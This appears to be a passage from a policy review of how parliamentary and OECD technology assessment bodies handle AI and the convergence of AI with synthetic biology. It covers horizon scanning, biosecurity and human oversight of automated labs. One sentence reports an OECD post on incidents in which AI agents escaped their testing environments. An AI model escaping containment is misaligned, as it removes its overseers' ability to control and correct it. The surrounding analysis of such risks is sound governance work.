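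An official who relied today on the description of AI in the institute's 2019 article would badly underestimate the technology. Its examples of everyday AI are search engines and the recommendations of Amazon and Netflix, and it describes AI as outclassing people at "some very specific skills", such as chess. But the article's question about who has the knowledge to take decisions is still relevant. In 2026 the Dutch government, answering questions from members of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the House of Representatives, warned that AI assistants which act on their own make it unclear who is responsible for what they do. Eppler and Heil (2025) make a similar distinction in *Generative KI für TA* between the performance of generative AI, which produces text and images and which developers keep improving, and the risks that come from its basic structure, which remain.

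So a long study can still be worth reading for its findings on accountability and values, if it keeps them separate from its account of current systems. Even values need occasional review, though. The 2017 list would still serve, but what "control over technology" requires of a ministry changes when software can act as well as advise.

### Assessments of AI in 2025 and 2026

Several assessment bodies now use short or repeated formats for AI. The Austrian parliament receives regular monitoring reports made up of short briefs. One of these, ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025), explains AI agents in six pages. The Austrian academy's technology assessment institute, which also runs NanoTrust, wrote it with German colleagues in May 2025. The full report for that month, ÖAW-ITA's *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2025), also updates an earlier brief on brain organoids. A year later, ÖAW-ITA's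 *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2026) covered AI's effects on the labour market, including the risk that skilled service workers lose their skills.

The German parliament took up AI agents more than a year after the Austrian brief. On 24 June 2026 its research committee approved a new programme for TAB, the parliament's technology assessment office, which includes a project on the potential and risks of AI agents. The programme consists of three full assessments and nine compact studies, which TAB will carry out one after another until the end of 2027, and six short topic briefs. According to TAB's activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025*, the choice between a broad and a compact analysis depends on how complex and urgent the subject is.

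TAB's procedure is slow, but it gives TAB access to decision makers that many assessors lack. The committee drew on about 50 proposals from all the parliamentary groups and specialist committees. According to TAB (2025), members from the different parties usually agree on the topics by consensus, and the finished reports enter parliamentary debate as official papers. However, if the study of AI agents were among the last to appear, there would be time for about five more doublings between its approval and its publication.

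The Rathenau Instituut has published both a series of articles on AI in science and a full report on generative AI in science, which came out in October 2026. For the fifth article, *AI in de wetenschap 5*, published on 8 October 2026, the institute interviewed ten mathematicians and physicists. Most used commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude, often at their own expense, and a few were experimenting with agents. *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* (Monterie, 2026), a Dutch trade press article, describes deep divisions among the experts. The institute identified seven areas where the Netherlands has to make choices, such as research funding and scientific publishing, and sketched scenarios for 2040 that range from very limited use of AI to a science built around it.

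The institute is also holding citizen dialogues on the digital future from 2025 to 2027. Three years would be far too long for a survey of what AI can do, but people's hopes and fears probably change more slowly. In September 2026 the project leader reported a good deal of unease and resistance in an interim account, published in a Dutch magazine for public officials as *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (Van Trigt, 2026).

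## The OECD's later work on horizon scanning and on biology with AI

National assessors have adapted to AI by writing shorter reports or repeating them. The same pressure shaped the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), a general method for governing new technologies that carries the name of BNCT's parent committee. In it the OECD admits that the release of generative AI "took many by surprise". The Framework has five elements:

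1. Guiding values. Governments decide which values a technology should serve, starting from those that liberal democracies share, and build them into research agendas, design and regulation.
2. Strategic intelligence. Governments use horizon scanning, foresight and TA to learn where a technology may be going.
3. Stakeholder engagement. Companies, civil society and citizens take part early, and organisers make sure that the loudest interests do not dominate.
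4. Agile regulation. Regulators review their rules in cycles and let firms test products under supervision. Voluntary standards and codes of conduct supplement the law.
5. International cooperation. Countries agree on what counts as evidence, and later on common norms.

Strategic intelligence is the second element, but the others rely on it because regulators can't prepare for a technology they haven't noticed. The OECD divides it into three steps. Officials first scan for weak signals. They then "diagnose" each technology along six dimensions to judge how much concern it deserves and whether it is ready for government action. They carry out a full appraisal, with more tools and people, only after this diagnosis.

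The diagnosis helps balance speed against depth, a problem that the 2023 paper left open. A ministry that picks up forty signals cannot assess forty technologies properly, but it could diagnose all of them in a few weeks and then assess the three that look most important. However, a quick diagnosis requires knowledge that is missing early on. In 1930, it would probably have classed chlorofluorocarbons as a safety improvement, and they would not have received a full assessment.

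### How ministers received the Framework

Science ministers met in Paris on 23 and 24 April 2024. Science|Business, a research policy news outlet, reported that they endorsed the Framework and that the countries present included a few outside the OECD, such as Argentina, the Philippines and Thailand. The OECD's web page *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* uses the milder word "welcomed", and neither endorsing nor welcoming the Framework creates an obligation.

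China sent representatives below ministerial level and did not endorse the Framework. The lack of China's endorsement is a gap because the OECD warns that competition between countries can weaken controls on risky technologies. Starting from the values of liberal democracies probably made the text easier for OECD members to accept and harder for China.

Science|Business also called the Framework "rather high-level and abstract". The OECD has since made it more concrete in two fields. A neurotechnology toolkit, released at the Paris meeting, uses the five elements to organise possible actions under 13 goals. The OECD and the World Health Organization have developed TArGET Health, a tool that helps officials assess new health technologies and choose a response.

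### Synthetic biology, AI and automation

In *Synthetic biology, AI and automation*, published at the end of 2025, the OECD attempts the kind of assessment it recommends to others. The paper covers a clear example of convergence, in which biologists use AI models and laboratory robots to redesign living things. Following the Framework, the OECD describes concrete cases in which the technologies already work together and considers how each could develop. From this analysis it identifies issues for governments, such as biosecurity, the supply of data and human oversight, and offers policy options for each.

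The OECD's *Technology convergence* (2025), a chapter in that year's *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook*, covers the same convergence and explains what AI adds, including prediction. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Laboratories used to work out these shapes through slow and costly experiments. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, such as DNA. Other models learn from large datasets on genes and traits to predict what will happen if a researcher switches a gene off.

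AI also helps with manufacturing. Engineered microbes can already produce flavours, fragrances and medicines by fermentation, and AI can help design their genes and adjust the production process. To find biodegradable replacements for plastics, researchers use neural networks to predict the properties of candidate materials, which microbes could then produce. A more experimental use is in living materials, such as a film of bacteria that filters water.

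Much of this work is combined in a "biofoundry", an automated laboratory that repeats a four-step cycle. Suppose a company wants an enzyme that survives higher temperatures. A model designs a few hundred variants, robots build the DNA and produce the enzymes, instruments test them in heat, and the model learns from the results before designing the next batch. The OECD cites a University of Wisconsin–Madison study in which such a system engineered proteins three to six times faster than the university's researchers.

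That is a large gain, but it applies to only one stage. If laboratory engineering takes two of the ten years between an idea and a product, a fivefold speed-up saves about 1.6 years. Safety tests, regulatory approval and factory construction would take as long as before. Biofoundries are also expensive to run, and the OECD calls the shortage of people who understand AI, automation and molecular biology a serious bottleneck. Governments can easily neglect training. Israel's national programme for combining biology with engineering, which the OECD presents as a model, put more than $80 million of public money into industrial research and development, but only a little over $2 million into training.

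### The risks

Biosafety, which concerns accidents, and biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, both become harder to manage when AI makes biological design faster and open to more people. Tools that help researchers make useful organisms could also help someone who wants to do harm. The OECD presents managing these risks as a trade-off with open science. Published data and models let other scientists check results and build on them, but anyone else can use them too. Companies have their own reasons for secrecy, so a government that asks for more openness may face objections from both security officials and industry.

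Human oversight is a less familiar problem. In a fully automated cycle, robots can build a design that no person has looked at. The OECD wants people to keep a meaningful role in the process so that someone can check quality, make value judgements and take legal responsibility, but it does not say how much autonomy is right. If each round takes a day and a scientist needs two more days to review it, ten rounds take 30 days instead of 10, and a competitor without reviews will finish first. A laboratory could instead have the scientist set limits in advance and stop the machines only when a design falls outside them. This would be much faster, but it works only if the scientist has foreseen which designs are dangerous.

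The remaining risks are more practical. A few companies may come to control the biological data on which the models depend, and outsiders often cannot tell how a database was built or how good it is. Laboratories also need particular chemicals, whose supply proved fragile during the COVID-19 pandemic. Criminals or spies could attack a laboratory's computers, many of which were not designed with such attacks in mind, and cause anything from delays to the release of a hazardous substance. Some organisms, such as bacteria that break down pollution, are meant for use outdoors, and regulators may lack ecological data on the places where they will live. One of the OECD's most specific suggestions is to fill that gap with more research on biodiversity.

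### The assessment against the eight criteria

The assessment meets the 2023 criteria best on scope and purpose. It covers three technologies and what happens when they combine, and an expert report suits its aim of informing governments. The issues are interdisciplinary, since biologists alone could hardly deal with data ownership, security and labour. The assessment is also anticipatory, because the OECD considers how each case might develop. Its values, a commitment to human rights and democratic principles, come from the Framework.

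Participation is weaker. The OECD planned to present the paper to the public on 27 May 2026, according to *OECD Will Hold Webinar on Policy Paper on Synthetic Biology, AI*, a notice from a US law firm (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The OECD's *A forward look at synthetic biology and AI convergence* (2026) lists speakers from universities, technology companies and government, and the audience could ask questions. But this discussion took place about half a year after publication, so it could influence only the OECD's later work.

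The OECD's independence is also open to question. It has no product to sell, so it is in a better position than a company that helps write a research agenda. But *Synthetic biology*, an OECD announcement from February 2025, lists technology assessments among the ways the organisation could support synthetic biology's role in the economy. This is a milder form of the tension in South Korea's biotechnology law. An assessor who hopes a technology will succeed can still describe its risks honestly, but may find it hard to conclude that a line of research should stop.

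The paper's usability is mixed. An official can easily find and use the policy options for each issue, but the OECD's own recommendation is further analysis, for example of how to monitor the technology, how to govern it flexibly and where countries could work together. This is defensible when so much is uncertain, but slow for a field that depends on AI. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that METR reported in 2026, the time horizons of AI systems would have grown about tenfold in the year since the paper came out. Monitoring is the most urgent of the three topics because a government that tracks the field continuously does not have to wait for the next assessment.

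### Which part of the OECD deals with AI

BNCT deals with AI where it merges with another field. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee handles AI policy as such, and since 2024 the OECD has combined this work with that of the Global Partnership on AI, previously a separate international initiative. A recent post on their joint website, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, discusses incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments. The site also offers the OECD AI Principles, a monitor of AI incidents and an index of how far countries have put the principles into practice. Organisations that develop advanced AI can use the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework to report on how they handle risks.

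BNCT's advice therefore reaches AI mainly through biology. If a university uses a public grant to build a model that designs proteins, the research ministry funding it is part of BNCT's natural audience and could make a security review a condition of the grant. The ministry has much less influence over a company that releases a general-purpose chatbot able to answer advanced questions about biology. That company is more likely to deal with officials who follow the OECD's AI work, and they may know little about laboratories. Someone has to connect the two groups, and a joint assessment would be one way to do it.

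The papers' stated authorship does little to show who was responsible for them. The Framework is credited to the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy, while library records for the synthetic biology assessment, the advanced materials report and the horizon scanning guide list only the OECD as author. The materials report has the clearest link to BNCT, because in 2023 Robinson listed advanced materials as a continuing interest of BNCT's delegates.

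### Advanced materials

The OECD's *Steering the future of advanced materials* (2025) uses case studies from around the world to show how governments apply strategic intelligence to materials such as graphene. Robinson had illustrated the approach with food packaging. An analyst maps the chain from material science to the shops, adds a new nanomaterial, and looks for points where its adoption could stall. The material may be toxic, retailers may see no benefit in it, or a town may have no plant that can compost the packaging. Such a map is useful early because it needs little data on the material.

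### What 129 horizon scans have in common

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), a guide for policymakers, draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, some from units inside a single government and others from international initiatives. Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute for innovation research, did part of the groundwork and describes its contribution in *Scan of scans*. The institute gathered and synthesised 64 openly available technology scans from the same years and helped to classify the organisations that carry them out.

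The reliance on open material probably affects the result, because defence ministries and intelligence services also scan for new technologies and have good reasons to keep their most interesting findings secret. A collection of published scans therefore shows more about what governments are willing to discuss than about everything they are watching.

The key technologies the OECD identifies include advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, which have consequences for security, resilience and sustainability. These are reasonable priorities but hardly early signals. Governments had national strategies for quantum technology well before 2020, and advanced materials regularly appear on official lists of critical technologies. Agreement between scans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because scanning teams read one another's reports. If a technology appears in thirty reports,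 thirty teams may have noticed it independently, or one team may have noticed it and the others followed. A useful scan would have to name something narrower, such as a particular way of making a material, and explain what would change if it worked.

The OECD also warns that early signals are difficult to interpret. If ten of 1,000 new developments will turn out to matter, a very good scanning team might flag eight of them and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, or about 50. Only about one in seven of the 58 flagged developments would then be important. The team could demand stronger evidence before flagging anything, but such evidence usually arrives too late for an early warning.

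Generative AI illustrates the same difficulty. OpenAI publicly described its GPT-3 language model in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made the technology famous, and anyone who scanned the research literature could have found the paper. But most governments lacked a reason to treat it as more important than hundreds of others, and finding more papers would not have given them one.

This limits what AI can add to scanning, although the OECD counts its use among the recent advances in method. Software can sort papers, patents and news reports by topic, identify fast-growing groups and summarise them for an analyst. That saves a lot of reading and may turn up work that a small team would miss. But a topic can grow quickly just because it is fashionable, and a company that publicises its product heavily will leave more traces than a laboratory that seeks little publicity. In the example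 above, a system that scanned ten times as many developments at the same accuracy would list about 580 entries, and people would still have to decide which ones deserve attention.

The OECD calls for robust standards and more international collaboration. Standards would especially help readers compare scans, because a health agency looking three years ahead and a defence ministry looking twenty years ahead may mean very different things by "bioengineering". If every scan stated its time frame, sources and reasons for including a technology, readers could also check later which warnings had been right.

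### The international hub

The 2023 paper proposed an international hub that would be more permanent than a collection of scans, but there is little sign that the hub exists. In the October 2024 statement to the United Nations commission, Robinson listed the OECD's activities in strategic intelligence as building capacity, sharing good practice and doing assessments, and did not mention a hub. Governments and others regularly discuss particular technologies at the OECD's Global Forum on Technology, but a forum for discussion does not by itself collect assessments or check them against each other.

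The guide brought 129 exercises together once, but a hub would have to do this every year and would need funding for it. Smaller countries would gain most from a hub, since they could read a Dutch or American study before commissioning their own.

### The Recommendation on biotechnology

The OECD Recommendation on emerging biotechnologies is further along, but late. In February 2025 the OECD announced it as a Recommendation on responsible innovation in synthetic biology. That September, BNCT's secretary, David Winickoff (spelled "Wijnkoop" in the newspaper), described the plans in Asia Economy's *[Interview] OECD to Include Biosecurity and Data Access in Recommendations*. The text was then due in April 2026, and an expert group was about to discuss a draft in South Korea. Winickoff expected it to cover biosecurity, cross-border access to biological data, technology exchange between biofoundries,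 and public goals such as ending hunger and disease.

The April date passed. Sarliève and García's preparatory paper, which the United Kingdom helped to fund, gave the end of 2026 as the new date and "emerging biotechnologies" as the wider subject. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that the OECD Council had adopted the text.

The delay may have helped the synthetic biology assessment have some effect. The assessment came out about two months after the experts met in South Korea to discuss the draft, and only about four months before the original deadline. The later deadline gave delegates most of a year to use it. They also had the OECD's *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology*, which compares national policies under the five elements of the Framework. If the final Recommendation covers human oversight of automated laboratories or control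 over biological data, that would be the best available evidence that an OECD assessment had influenced an OECD decision, although the drafters may already have had the same ideas.

The closest precedent for how governments would use the Recommendation is the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on neurotechnology. Five years later, Science|Business found many guidelines and declarations on the subject but very few laws. Chile, which had written protection for brain data into its constitution in 2021, was still working out how to enforce it.
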